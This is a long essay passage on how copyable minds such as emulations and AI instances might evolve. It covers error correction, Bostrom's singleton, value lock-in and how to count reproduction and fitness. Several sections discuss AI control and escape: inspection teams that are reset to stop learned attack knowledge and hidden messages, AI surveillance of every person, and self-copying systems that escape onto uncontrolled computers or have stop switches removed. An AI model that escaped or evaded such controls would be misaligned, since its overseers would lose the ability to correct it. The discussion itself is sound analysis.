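Errors could still spread without changing the instructions. A robot arm that fails to attach one carbon atom might build arms with the same fault. But if the fault let a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, the faulty devices would need about 100 million rounds of copying to double in number relative to the others. Without deaths, a population that began with one device would use up the atoms in the visible universe in fewer than 270 rounds. So the selection term in Price's equation would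 be positive but negligible.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, advised designers to suppress variation. A checksum could act as an activation key, so that a mutant machine stops building or destroys itself. They also advised against sexual reproduction and the exchange of instructions between different kinds of machine. They warned that machines become less safe as they learn from more sources and pass more memory to their offspring. *To evolve or not to evolve*, a proposal for self-replicating machines in space, combines error correction with neural weights that are fixed so that the machines cannot learn while they work. As a further precaution, people on Earth would control the supply of sodium and chlorine that the machines need to replicate.

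These rules suit a machine that will always do the same job. For copyable minds, they would rule out much of what makes copying useful, such as passing on what mind A's first instance learned about contract law.

Exact copying also does not remove differences that already exist. If a firm has two saved states and customers prefer the first, the first will spread even though the computer copies both perfectly. Selection stops only when one type has taken over or both are equally successful.

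### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason for wanting to control evolution, which is that it could gradually eliminate every kind of being we care about while still producing complex and intelligent things. If so, the fact that evolution led from bacteria to us doesn't show that it tends towards better forms of life.

In one of his scenarios, emulations replace parts of their own minds with standard software modules that do the same work more efficiently. If they replace enough, there may be no conscious person left. The society could be technologically advanced but contain nobody whose welfare matters. This depends on whether the modules, or the systems built from them, are conscious, which nobody knows.

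In another scenario, the minds remain conscious but stop doing anything except work. Humour, music and play may have evolved partly because they helped our ancestors show off their abilities to mates and allies. If a mind could prove its abilities more easily, perhaps by letting an auditor inspect its software, selection would no longer favour spending time on jokes.

Fitness is therefore different from value. Suppose one lineage puts all its income into making copies and grows by 10% a year, while another spends a tenth of its income on music and friendship and grows by 9%. If they start out equal, the first will outnumber the second by two to one after about 76 years, and by almost 100 to one after 500. The second lineage loses share but keeps growing. It would shrink if the two competed for a fixed supply of hardware.

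One reply is that a mind can value music and still postpone it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems might be equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals. If so, competition would mostly not favour some values over others. A music-loving mind would copy itself as fast as its rivals and listen to music once the competition was over. This strategy works only if the competition ends and the mind still loves music by then.

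### The singleton

Bostrom concluded that people might be able to prevent these outcomes only by forming a *singleton*, a single decision-making authority that nobody can overthrow and that can regulate reproduction everywhere. A lineage that limits its copying while others do not loses ground to them. The singleton could be a democratic government or a dictatorship, and it could leave most decisions to others. It could tax lineages that give up valuable traits and subsidise those that keep them. Natural selection would continue, but these policies would change which traits are fit.

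In the music example, a tax that cut the first lineage's growth to 9% would keep the two lineages equal. The singleton would have to collect the tax everywhere, or the first lineage would move somewhere without it. The singleton would also have to act before minds spread too far into space for anyone to govern them.

Shulman argued that copying could help rival states form a singleton. If two governments staffed by copies of different minds signed a treaty on dangerous technology but did not trust each other's inspectors, they could send joint teams with copies from both sides, any of whom could raise the alarm. The inspectors' messages would be short and public, so they could not easily hide secrets in them. The teams would also regularly return to earlier saved versions of themselves, which would erase anything they had learned that might help in an attack.

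Shulman thought emulations would have a strong reason to accept such arrangements. If a lineage that fell behind could not pay for hardware, it might have to adopt any change that made it more productive, even one that risked insanity or altered its values.

### How long could goals stay fixed?

A singleton could itself change and stop enforcing its rules. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to prevent this. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. With AGI, an institution could pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it.

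Written rules always leave gaps. The people who wrote the Bible did not record enough of their views for us to know what they would think of a new technology. An institution with AGI could store entire minds, either emulations of its founders or AI systems that had studied its purpose in detail. When an unclear case came up, it would start a stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a judgement.

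The explanation might sway the answer, so the institution would start many copies and give each one the evidence in a different order. If their verdicts depended on the order, the institution would know that something other than the original goals was affecting them. Copies that knew less could question those that knew more, to check whether the better-informed copies had abandoned a principle. Other AI systems would do the everyday work, under supervision and with frequent resets to a tested state. If an argument kept unsettling the copies, the institution could stop them from hearing it. A very cautious institution might halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

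Enforcement would require overwhelming economic and military power and enough loyal AI systems to do all the institution's essential work. The institution could assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, hardware roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year for each person watched, which is far more than the average person produces. Finnveden and colleagues expected that price to fall substantially. They also thought much less surveillance might be enough, provided it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, establishing a rival power, or leaving for space outside the institution's control.

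They describe several ways in which the plan could fail:

- Developers might not learn how to give AI systems the intended goals before AGI is in wide use. The likely result would then be rule by AI systems with other goals.
- The major powers might never create a dominant institution. The argument assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military power supports one.
- AI systems might change their goals in some way that nobody has anticipated.
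- A cyberattack might do worldwide damage because power was so centralised.
- Alien civilisations might be stronger, and usable resources will eventually run out.

Some goals also can't stay fixed this way, because they include a commitment to staying open to change. If careful moral reasoning led every institution that tried it to similar conclusions, only those that refused to try it would keep their original goals.

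Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating. But to have even a 50% chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need an average risk of failure below about 7 in 10 million per year. No human institution has a record that could support such an estimate. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) also thinks digital societies could be stable for billions of years, since they could keep several copies of anything important and reverse any changes. But on his blog, Cold Takes, he lists this as one of the weakest points in his argument that this century could be the most important in history.

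### Change through learning and redesign

Error correction ensures that a computer runs a mind correctly, but as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, a mind that is running correctly can still change its views. If a system's goals were cleanly separated from the rest of it, the operator could protect the goals and let the rest learn. But they point out that humans seem to store their values in a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AI systems are similar, an operator may not be able to keep their values from changing without also limiting what they learn.

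Suppose the operator runs each copy of A for one hour from the same saved state, and each year's new law takes five minutes to read. After 12 years, a copy would spend its whole hour reading. The operator could save a new state after the reading, but that would be a changed mind that somebody would have to test again.

*Deconfusing AI and evolution* raises the problem that whatever corrects errors in an AI system may itself contain errors and so need its own corrector, and so on without end. One answer is redundancy, which works well for random hardware faults because several unreliable machines can check one another. It is less convincing for errors of judgement. If every copy finds the same bad argument persuasive, checking them against one another will not reveal the error, and no original file records the right answer to a new question.

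Deliberate redesign creates a similar difficulty. When the operator edits A to argue less, the computer will copy the edited version as faithfully as the original. If the edit also made A worse at spotting fraud and nobody noticed, error correction would preserve that fault in every later copy.

### Rivals and escaped copies

An operator who keeps a mind unchanged may lose customers to one who improves theirs. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the dominant institution can ban better but less trustworthy systems. Without that power, exact copying would only let each operator decide whether its own lineage evolves, and operators whose lineages improved could still take over the market.

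Control is also difficult when many people share it. If 1,000 operators each have a 99.9% chance of keeping their copies under control for a year, the chance that all of them succeed is about 37%. The first failure could matter a great deal, even if no complex adaptation evolves. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined self-copying machines with a built-in switch that stops them after a while. A single mutation that disabled the switch could start an exponential outbreak, and with copyable minds, somebody could also remove the switch on purpose.

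Escaped copies could pass on whatever they had learned, and any that stopped checking their descendants for errors could also pass on changes to their programs. A singleton that found the escaped copies early could delete them all. If they reached computers it did not control, selection among them could continue there.

### Preserving bad values

Any method that keeps good values fixed would work equally well for bad ones. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten, but the old religion gradually returned after his death. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that he might have prevented this if he could have enforced stability. A modern ruler with his aims could leave behind saved copies of his mind and an army of loyal AI systems. Shulman thought that a police force of identical copies could protect a liberal democratic constitution or impose a permanent totalitarian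 regime.

A government could become permanent without any single decision to make it so. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to extend its expected life to centuries. Each step might look like a sensible precaution against war or runaway copying, so people might not notice when the process became irreversible.

Avoiding singletons would leave the competition that worried Bostrom. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all changes except those made through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, it could limit copying but let voters change the limit. This would be safer than fixing the limit permanently, but voters could change it only if the AI systems that enforce the law accepted the result. Whoever chose those systems' original saved states would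 have had to make the systems loyal to the vote rather than to a particular outcome.

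## Does making a copy count as reproduction?

Any authority that wanted to limit reproduction among copyable minds would first have to define it. Suppose a firm runs a million instances of one mind. If each instance is an offspring, the mind has reproduced a million times, and the instances form a population that could evolve. But one could also say that a single individual has grown very large, as a tree does by adding leaves, and has not reproduced. If the firm starts new instances only to replace ones that crash, the copying looks more like repair, as when skin replaces its cells.

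Whether copying counts as reproduction affects where we should expect selection to act. If a million copies are offspring, selection could favour an instance that attracted more copying at the expense of the others. If they are parts of one individual, selection would act mainly between that individual and its rivals. Calling the copies offspring or parts does not change how they behave, so we need to identify which facts about copying make one description more accurate.

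### What a parent has to contribute

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) contrasts reproduction with growth and with making artifacts. A tree that grows another branch has not made a new individual, and a bird that builds a nest has made something of a different kind from itself. A copied mind is of the same kind as the original. It is less clear that the copy is a new individual, or that the original is responsible for it, since a computer does the copying at an operator's command.

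On Dawkins's account, it hardly matters who does the copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the way we care about the text on a photocopied page and ignore the machine that did all the work. A saved state is therefore a replicator even though it never copies itself, and in Hull's terms the running instance is its interactor. Dawkins also described a selfish gene as all the replicas of one piece of DNA throughout the world. In that sense a million copies are still one gene, which is successful because it has so many copies.

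Kim Sterelny and two co-authors proposed a stricter version, in which each copy must produce further copies. Many AI instances would fail this test. If a firm starts a million instances from one master file and never copies any of them, they are a single generation of the file's offspring, with no descendants of their own.

The philosopher of biology James Griesemer thinks the replicator account leaves out too much of what living things do. He defines reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". *Material overlap* means that offspring consist partly of pieces of their parents, as when a bacterium splits into two daughters. *Developmental capacity* means that offspring can grow into things that reproduce in turn, which they usually cannot do at first. A scheme that Griesemer published with William Wimsatt separates reproduction from copying,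 which makes similar things out of separate material. Duplicating a file is copying in this sense, because the second disk contains no piece of the first. The new mind also doesn't need to develop, since an operator can copy it again immediately.

Viruses are a problem for this definition. When a retrovirus such as HIV infects a cell, the virus's genetic sequence enters the cell's DNA. The cell later uses that sequence to make the RNA and proteins for new virus particles. Apart from accidental recycling, no piece of the original particle ends up in its offspring. Retroviruses nevertheless evolve, so Godfrey-Smith concludes that Darwinian evolution does not require material overlap. Griesemer replied in 2014 that Godfrey-Smith had read too much into the requirement, and that his own main concern was that parents cause their progeny. A saved state could be a parent on that looser reading, because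 its structure causes the copy to have the same structure.

Godfrey-Smith's own account sorts reproducers by where their reproductive machinery is. *Simple reproducers*, such as bacteria, have the machinery inside them, though they still need food and suitable surroundings. *Collective reproducers*, such as animals, consist of parts that can themselves reproduce. *Scaffolded reproducers*, such as viruses and genes, rely on machinery outside themselves. A saved state is clearly scaffolded. An AI system that rented computers and copied itself onto them would be more independent. But it would not build the computers, whereas a bacterium builds the molecules that copy its DNA, so the system would still be more like a virus.

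Viruses evolve even though they are scaffolded reproducers, which rely on outside machinery to be copied, so relying on such machinery does not prevent a mind from evolving. But whoever owns the machinery has a chance to control the process, which cells rarely manage to do with viruses.

Passing on structure doesn't always create a new individual. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins of the same type misfold too, as in mad cow disease. The second protein already existed and only its shape has changed, so Godfrey-Smith doubts that this is reproduction. Similarly, training an existing AI model to behave like mind A gives that model some of A's traits without creating a new model. Loading A's saved state onto an empty machine is much closer to what a retrovirus does.

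### One plant or many?

Botanists have argued for decades about when a plant has reproduced and when it has only grown. A strawberry plant sends out runners, which take root and become what look like new plants. Botanists call each of these a *ramet*, and the whole set that grew from one seed a *genet*, or genetic individual. All the trunks in an aspen grove with a single root system are ramets of one genet. So are all the world's Red Delicious apple trees, because growers have propagated them from a single tree in Iowa. The apple trees closely parallel mind A, since people decide when to make another one.

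There is a good argument for counting only genets. An oak is one individual despite its many branches. An aspen grove has a different shape and its connections are underground, but neither difference should affect the count. A violet's runners are thin and break easily, yet its ramets form in much the same way as an aspen's. So if an oak is one individual, a patch of violets that grew from one seed seems to be one as well.

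Dandelions can make seeds without sex, and aphids go through an asexual stage, so the offspring are genetic copies of their mothers. In a 1977 article about the two, the biologist Daniel Janzen argued that all the dandelions descended in this way from one fertilised egg are parts of a single evolutionary individual, which he called "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots". By the same reasoning, a million identical instances of a mind running in several data centres would be one individual.

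Godfrey-Smith objects that Janzen's rule does not work for bacteria, because it implies that a bacterium that divides without mutating has only grown. If two strains share a dish and one spreads because it can tolerate a toxin, that is an obvious case of natural selection. But if neither strain mutated, the rule would imply that nothing in the dish had reproduced.

Godfrey-Smith also points out that the cells of a plant or animal are not genetically identical. Estimates of the mutation rate vary, but on the one he uses, two human cells each 40 divisions from a shared ancestor differ at about 144 letters of DNA. The branches of an old oak may have been diverging for centuries, and each produces its own pollen, so the oak would not count as an individual if individuals had to be genetically uniform.

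This second objection is weaker for AI systems, because computers can copy weights exactly. Janzen's rule would count each distinct set of weights as one individual, so even a tiny amount of further training would, oddly, create a new one. For emulations, the count depends on what is treated as the genes. If it is the whole state of the mind, two instances become different individuals within moments of starting, but if it is only the state they started from, they remain one individual even after years of separate lives.

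The objection about bacteria applies fully to copyable minds. If customers prefer one AI model to another, its instances multiply while the other's disappear, just as one strain replaces the other in the dish. Calling this the growth of one individual and the shrinkage of another would hide a change that selection explains well. For Godfrey-Smith, reproduction depends on whether one particular thing has produced another, even if the two are exact duplicates. In his terms, it concerns tokens rather than types. Two copies of a novel contain the same text (one type) but are two books (two tokens). If a strawberry's ramets vary, produce different numbers of further ramets and pass on their peculiarities, they can evolve, whether we call the process reproduction or only something like it.

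Janzen's count is still partly right. Copies that stay exact have no differences for selection to act on, so treating them as one individual loses information about how many there are, but not about evolution within the group.

Some cases do not fit either count well. Pinot meunier, a grape used in champagne, differs from its close relative Pinot noir because of a mutation in the outermost layer of cells at its growing points. Growers have propagated it from cuttings for hundreds of years, and each cutting includes all the layers. An outer-layer cell of a vine in France is therefore more closely related to an outer-layer cell of a vine in New Zealand than to the inner cells beside it. An AI instance can also have parts with separate ancestries. If an operator gives it newer weights but keeps its memory, one could count the result as the same individual or as a new one.

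### When a group of copies reproduces

A herd of buffalo grows and then splits in two. We could say that the herd has reproduced, or only that the buffalo have. In *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith suggests three features that make it more reasonable to say that a group has reproduced, and scores each one as 0, ½ or 1.

One feature is a *bottleneck*, a narrow stage in the life cycle, ideally a single cell. Another is *reproductive specialisation*, where only some parts of the group can give rise to a new group. In a honeybee colony, the queen and the drones reproduce and the workers do not. The third is *integration*, or how far the parts divide up the work and depend on one another. Humans score highly on all three. Oaks have much less specialisation, since every branch can produce pollen and seeds. Aspens also have a wider bottleneck, because a new trunk grows from a piece of root rather than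 a single cell. Slime moulds have no narrow bottleneck, because they form when many separate amoebae run short of food and crawl together. They do have some specialisation, since only some of the cells become spores.

Suppose a company consists of a thousand instances of mind A, and its owner founds a second company from one saved state. The bottleneck is as narrow as possible, so an edit to the saved state would reach all thousand workers in the new company. If the owner copies only the saved state and eventually deletes every working instance, reproductive specialisation is complete. A useful discovery that changed one worker's habits would disappear with that worker, like a mutation in a skin cell. If the workers also have different jobs and can't function without each other, the company is highly integrated. It would then make sense to treat the company as one reproducer with a thousand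 parts.

Now suppose any worker can copy itself, and the company grows by letting workers do this. When it becomes too large, the owner splits it between two buildings. This company is more like the buffalo herd, and the individual workers are better candidates for parents and offspring.

Godfrey-Smith calls the cells of an animal partly *de-Darwinized*. They still vary, divide and pass on mutations, but the way the body reproduces allows little lasting evolution among them. An owner could similarly limit evolution among instances by always starting new ones from the same file. But the owner could quickly reverse this by copying an instance that had done well, whereas a skin cell cannot naturally become the ancestor of a new human.

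A narrow bottleneck can occur without reproduction. In many species, most of an animal's cells die during metamorphosis, so the adult is something of a fresh start. But one caterpillar can become only one butterfly. Godfrey-Smith therefore distinguishes *replacement* from *multiplication*. Without multiplication, some types can do better than others only if the population keeps shrinking.

Computers often copy things without multiplying them. To move a mind to another server, the operator copies it there and deletes the original, which leaves the number of minds unchanged. Restarting a crashed instance from a backup also replaces an instance without adding one. But if the operator forgets to delete the original, or the supposedly crashed instance is still running, the same operation produces an extra mind.

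### Saved states and dormant seeds

A's first saved state, unused for a year, is a bit like a dormant seed. Both preserve an organised structure while doing almost nothing, and both can become active later, when conditions may have changed. The best comparison is a dandelion seed produced without sex, because it contains a copy of its mother's genes. A seed is a young plant that has not started growing, so the comparison suggests that the operator created an offspring of A by saving A's state.

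*Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, Hamant and colleagues, 2026) lists seed dormancy among the arrangements that may disadvantage an individual, or make no difference to it, but help a larger system persist. Backups fit this description because they take up storage and do no work, but allow a lineage to continue if every running instance fails.

However, a seed is used up when it germinates, whereas the operator started three instances from A's first saved state and could start a thousand more. In this respect the file is more like a tree from which a nursery takes cuttings. Seeds also age and eventually die, while an operator can keep a file intact by checking and recopying it.

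A saved state may not be an offspring. If an operator saved a mind, switched it off and resumed a single instance a year later, we would more naturally say that the mind had been inactive than that it had reproduced. The same file becomes a means of reproduction when the operator starts a second instance from it. So we can't tell whether saving a mind is reproduction until we know how somebody will use the file.

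Saved states and instances could both belong to one life cycle, much like the two forms of a fern. A leafy fern releases spores, which grow into small, flat plants that look nothing like their parent. These produce sex cells, which fuse and grow into leafy ferns again, so the same form returns every second generation. Similarly, an operator starts an instance from a file and later saves the instance as another file. We can count minds at either stage, but adding the two totals would count some of them twice.

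### Counting mind A's births and deaths

The totals for A's year vary widely with what we count as an individual. The table counts anything that began on or after 1 January as a birth. It leaves out whatever was running before that date, except that it takes A's lineage as already existing.

| What we count | Individuals during the year | Births | Deaths | Left the following January |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
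| Running instances | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Saved states | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lineages | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The four instances are the three that the operator started on 1 January and the one that resulted from the merger. The deaths are the deletion of the third instance and the end of the first and second, assuming that merging ended both. If we say instead that the first instance survived and absorbed the second, there were only three births and two deaths. Biology has a precedent for this difficulty, because two human embryos occasionally fuse in the womb and develop into one baby. People count one birth and don't record a death.

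The population fell from three to one if we count instances, grew from one to two if we count saved states, and stayed the same if we count lineages.

All three counts leave something out. If the operator deleted the merged instance, the instance count would fall to zero, even though the operator could restart A from either file. The count of saved states misses the edit that made the second instance less argumentative, because nobody has saved an instance with that change. The lineage count includes every event but doesn't distinguish between them. It also needs a rule for when a branch becomes a separate lineage. Although the edit might have created a new individual under Janzen's rule, A's lineage can grow or die out but can't reproduce as long as it includes everything derived from A.

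### Selection without reproduction

Even if lineages never reproduce, some may last longer than others. Granite contains quartz, which resists weathering, and feldspar, which gradually turns to clay, so most beaches consist largely of quartz. The biologist Leigh Van Valen described this as natural selection in the nonliving world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mathieu Charbonneau, Ford Doolittle and several others have argued that differences in how long things last can be enough for evolution by natural selection. Charbonneau holds that such evolution does not need lines of parents and offspring. Doolittle has considered the simplest case, a shrinking population whose members neither reproduce nor compete.

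In *From survivors to replicators*, Bourrat (2013) used computer simulations to connect selection without reproduction to ordinary selection. He started with 5,000 "survivors", which could not reproduce. Each had a fixed chance of surviving each round, chosen at random between 0 and 99%. The hardier ones lasted longer, but the population soon died out.

Bourrat then replaced one survivor with an individual that could have offspring but could not pass on that ability. This delayed extinction until about round 700 in a typical run. When he instead let the individual pass the ability to at most 20% of its offspring, the population shrank at first but recovered by about round 100. The types most likely to survive still made up only about 5% of the population, because offspring did not inherit their parents' survival rates. When he made survival rates perfectly heritable, those types took over.

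In the last two simulations, inheritance could evolve. In one, random mutations made reproducers slightly better or worse at passing on the ability to reproduce, and after about 104,000 rounds more than 99.5% of the population could reproduce. In the other, everyone could already reproduce, but parents at first did not pass on their survival rates. Accurate inheritance evolved after about 133,000 rounds. Average survival had barely improved until then, but it rose quickly to the maximum afterwards.

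Bourrat concludes that reproduction and heredity can be products of natural selection instead of conditions for it. His simulations support this only in part, because he added the first reproducer himself instead of having selection produce it, and gave it the highest survival rate and fertility the model allowed. He also assumed that small mutations could improve inheritance. The simulations do show that selection can turn poor reproduction into reliable reproduction. For example, if escaped AI systems only occasionally produced copies that could copy themselves, selection might favour the systems that did so more reliably, provided they did not die out first.

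The philosopher Samir Okasha calls selection among survivors "weak" and uninteresting because he thinks it cannot produce adaptations. Bourrat thinks it could in principle, with enough luck or an enormous population, but concedes that complex adaptations would be nearly impossible without reproduction. To see why, suppose that each mind has a one-in-a-million chance per month of a particular useful change. A single improved mind would wait about a million months, on average, for the next improvement. If it first made a million copies that varied independently, one of them would probably have the next improvement within a few months.

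Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, thinks a single entity can build up complex adaptations without reproducing. For example, a lock might have 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, and open only for one sequence. Guessing the whole sequence at random, once per second, would take about 10²⁵ years. But if each wheel stops when it reaches the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes when the wheels have to be solved in a fixed order, and about a minute and a half when they can be solved in any order. The search needs only one lock, which never has to reproduce.

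Arthur proposes three conditions to replace Lewontin's. An entity's features must vary randomly over time, some of its states must persist longer than others, and the variation must be slow enough for earlier gains to survive. He applies them to Pando, an aspen grove in Utah that covers about 40 hectares. New trunks come up within 30 or 40 metres of old ones and last longer in better places. He argues that the grove's shape and density can therefore adapt to the land, even though there is only one Pando.

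The lock example shows that a search is much faster when it keeps partial successes, but it assumes that correct letters stay in place. In a population, better variants become more common because they reproduce more. A single mind would need some other way to keep what works. An instance that regularly changed its notes at random might have one, if useful notes lasted longer than useless ones. A saved state on a disk does not meet Arthur's conditions, because it doesn't change. Neither does a set of a hundred saved states from which a firm deletes the worst one each month. Arthur would call that process a sieve, since it cannot produce anything better than the best saved state the firm started with.

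Arthur also counts the training of neural networks as cumulative selection. Training changes the network's weights in small steps, using randomly chosen examples, and weights that already work well change less. This case seems doubtful, because each step goes in a direction calculated to reduce errors on those examples. Arthur says that learning French is not cumulative selection, because nobody does it by talking random gibberish until French people reply, but training a network isn't a random search of that kind either.

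Thomas and colleagues are more cautious than Arthur about what persistence can explain. They think it can produce cumulative change when combined with growth or reproduction at some level, but that change is otherwise more likely to be temporary. They also restrict their approach to cases where several arrangements coexist and can be compared, whereas Arthur applies his to single entities, including the whole Earth. The disagreement is partly about words, since Arthur is willing to let biologists reserve "evolution" for populations that reproduce. Both sides allow for change that counting births would miss.

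### Which count to use

We should count running instances to measure how much work copyable minds are doing, or how many could misbehave at once. Saved states matter more for judging whether a mind could come back after somebody shut it down. Lineages are the natural unit for predicting whether the descendants of a few minds will end up controlling most of the hardware. Questions about evolution are harder because the right unit depends on how people make the copies.

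Suppose one instance among a million changes in a way that makes operators slightly more likely to want copies of it. If every new instance still comes from the same master file, the change will disappear when that instance does, so the million instances are parts of one reproducer, at least for predicting evolution. If operators copy working instances along with what they have learned, the change can spread, and those instances are parents. Operators might also copy an instance only to replace one that has failed. Restarting the failed instance from its own backup is repair, but replacing it with a copy of a more successful instance is reproduction, because it lets one mind's descendants displace another's.

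Most chatbots are close to the first case, because their instances all start from the same weights and usually pass nothing on. An AI agent that keeps its own notes could be a parent if its owner copied those notes whenever the agent did well. An emulation could be a parent too, since saving it preserves everything it has learned.

The same minds can also change roles. Suppose a firm restarts its million workers from a master file every night. Once a year, it replaces that file with a saved state of its best worker. For most of the year, nothing that happens to a worker affects later ones. When the firm replaces the file, one worker becomes the ancestor of every worker in the following year, and the other 999,999 leave no descendants.

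## How to measure the fitness of a copyable mind

Once we know which minds are parents, we still have to decide how successful each has been. A biologist can usually count an animal's offspring, but the same count for a copyable mind depends on choices that may be unrelated to its success.

An operator who wants a thousand documents checked could start one instance to check them all, or start a thousand and delete each after one document. Starting a thousand gives the mind a thousand times as many offspring, but the mind does the same work and is no more likely to be in use next year. Speed also distorts the count, because one instance running at ten times normal speed can do the work of ten. And a mind with no running instances today could have thousands tomorrow if somebody has saved its state.

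### Four possible measures

In a hypothetical example, the owner of lineage X starts 10,000 instances a day and deletes each after a minute. Lineage Y consists of ten instances that run continuously at ten times normal speed. Lineage Z has no running instances, but its owner keeps a saved state in each of five countries. If running a mind ten times faster takes ten times as much computing, the three lineages compare as follows.

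| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New instances per day | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Instances running at once, on average | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Computing per day, in hours at normal speed | 167 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Places with a saved state | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The number of new instances is the easiest figure to inflate, because an owner can raise it by splitting the same work into shorter jobs.

The amount of computing a lineage uses is harder to inflate, because somebody has to pay for it. This measure also treats one fast instance and ten slow ones alike. Two mathematical models use it. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the finance researchers Lo and Zhao (2026) define an individual as the fixed amount of computing needed to run one copy of a reference model, so a large model counts as several individuals. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist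 Harris (2026) defines a program's fitness as the amount of computing that humans allocate to its descendants. But computing doesn't account for efficiency. If engineers found a way to run lineage Y on half the hardware, its computing would fall by half, even though the same ten minds were doing the same work.

Persistence is the right measure if we want to know whether a mind will still exist in a century, and Z may well do best by that measure. But a file that nobody opens could last indefinitely without affecting anything else.

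The long-run growth of the lineage combines these measures. It is the rate at which the computing used by a mind and its descendants will grow over many generations, allowing for the chance that they fail or restart from a file. This is the most useful measure for predicting evolution, but it concerns the future, so nobody can read it directly from a server's records.

### Expected and actual success

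Philosophers of biology faced a similar problem with ordinary organisms. If the fittest animals are by definition those that leave the most offspring, then saying that the fittest leave the most offspring explains nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes the most popular solution, the *propensity view*, which defines fitness as expected rather than actual reproductive success. On this view, fitness is a disposition, and an organism can be fit without leaving many offspring, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

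Mind A's first saved state has been idle for a year, so its actual success over that year was zero. But if there is a 10% chance that the firm will start 1,000 instances from it next year, the expected number of new instances is 100. This figure depends on the firm's plans as well as on A's abilities, just as a deer's fitness depends partly on how many wolves there are. A propensity always depends on both the individual and its surroundings.

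Copying could make propensities easier to measure. Some philosophers think that biologists can measure only the fitness of traits, because an individual organism's fitness is inaccessible. A deer lives only once, but an operator could start 1,000 instances from one saved state, send them to different customers and count how many customers ask for more. The result would be a fair estimate of the saved state's fitness if the customers were typical and the instances did not take work from one another.

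Even a perfect estimate of the expected number of offspring can mislead. Brandon compared an organism that has two offspring every year with one that alternates between one and three. Both average two. If the parents die each year, the steady organism has 2^10 = 1,024 descendants after ten generations, while the other has only 3^5 = 243. (The encyclopedia gives 512 for the steady organism, which is the number after nine generations.)

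Brandon's solution was to subtract a correction for variation, which biologists would have to work out separately for each case. Pence and Ramsey, in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, argue that such examples refute only the idea that fitness is the expected number of offspring, and that a better formula can save the propensity view. They consider every possible future for an individual's descendants and weight each one by its probability. If N(t) is the number of descendants after t generations, and E means the average over possible futures, their formula amounts to

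F = exp( lim E[ln N(t)] / t ), as t grows without limit

F is roughly the factor by which the lineage typically multiplies in each generation. Taken literally, the formula makes F zero for any lineage with even a small chance of dying out, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It works better for lineages that may shrink drastically but always leave something behind, such as a file.

### Why shared failures matter

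The formula averages logarithms because growth multiplies across generations. A lineage that triples and then shrinks to 1% of that size ends at 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 times its original size, even though the average of 3 and 0.01 is about 1.5. The *geometric mean*, which is the nth root of the product of the growth factors over n generations, reflects this decline. Here it is the square root of 0.03, or about 0.17. *Non-genetic variability* (2020) describes the logarithm of a population's size as a random walk and shows that the population will eventually die out unless the average step is positive.

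Suppose every generation has a 10% chance of a failure that hits a whole lineage at once, such as a bug in software that all its instances use. Lineage P triples in a good generation, but a failure reduces it to 1% of its size. The owner of lineage Q spends some of its income on separate backups, so Q only doubles in a good generation but keeps its size after a failure.

| | Good generation (90%) | Failure (10%) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
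|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | × 3 | × 0.01 | 2.70 | 1.70 |
| Q | × 2 | × 1 | 1.90 | 1.87 |

P's geometric mean is 3^0.9 × 0.01^0.1, or about 1.70. Over ten generations with one failure, P grows 197-fold and Q grows 512-fold. If they start out equal, Q is about 14,000 times as large as P after 100 generations with ten failures.

P's higher arithmetic mean comes from a minority of lucky histories. After ten generations, P's expected size is about 20,700 times its starting size, compared with 613 times for Q. But P is ahead of Q only if no failure has occurred, and the chance of that is 35%.

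Q's advantage can take a long time to show. P still has about a 32% chance of being ahead after 100 generations, and that chance falls to 2% only after about 1,000 generations, or 500 years at two generations a year. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) takes limited time horizons and the risk of extinction into account, and notes that the geometric mean can be a poor guide in finite populations. If failures occurred in fewer than about 8% of generations, P would win in the long run.

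A common shortcut estimates the logarithm of the geometric mean by taking the logarithm of the arithmetic mean and subtracting half the variance divided by the square of the arithmetic mean. This works when growth varies little. For P it gives a geometric mean of 2.56, which would wrongly rank P above Q, because the shortcut greatly underestimates the effect of losing 99% of a lineage at once. However, *Navigating Uncertainty* (2024) shows that more variation can raise the geometric mean when the unusual generations are mostly very good ones.

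P is at a disadvantage because its instances fail together. If they failed independently, about a tenth of a large lineage would fail in each generation, the lineage would grow by a factor of 2.70 each time, and P would easily beat Q. *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (2011) describes this effect using correlation. If the success of individuals has variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then the variance of a large group's average success is ρσ². The accurate copying that gives these minds near-perfect heredity also means that exact copies share all their inherited flaws, so ρ can be close to 1.

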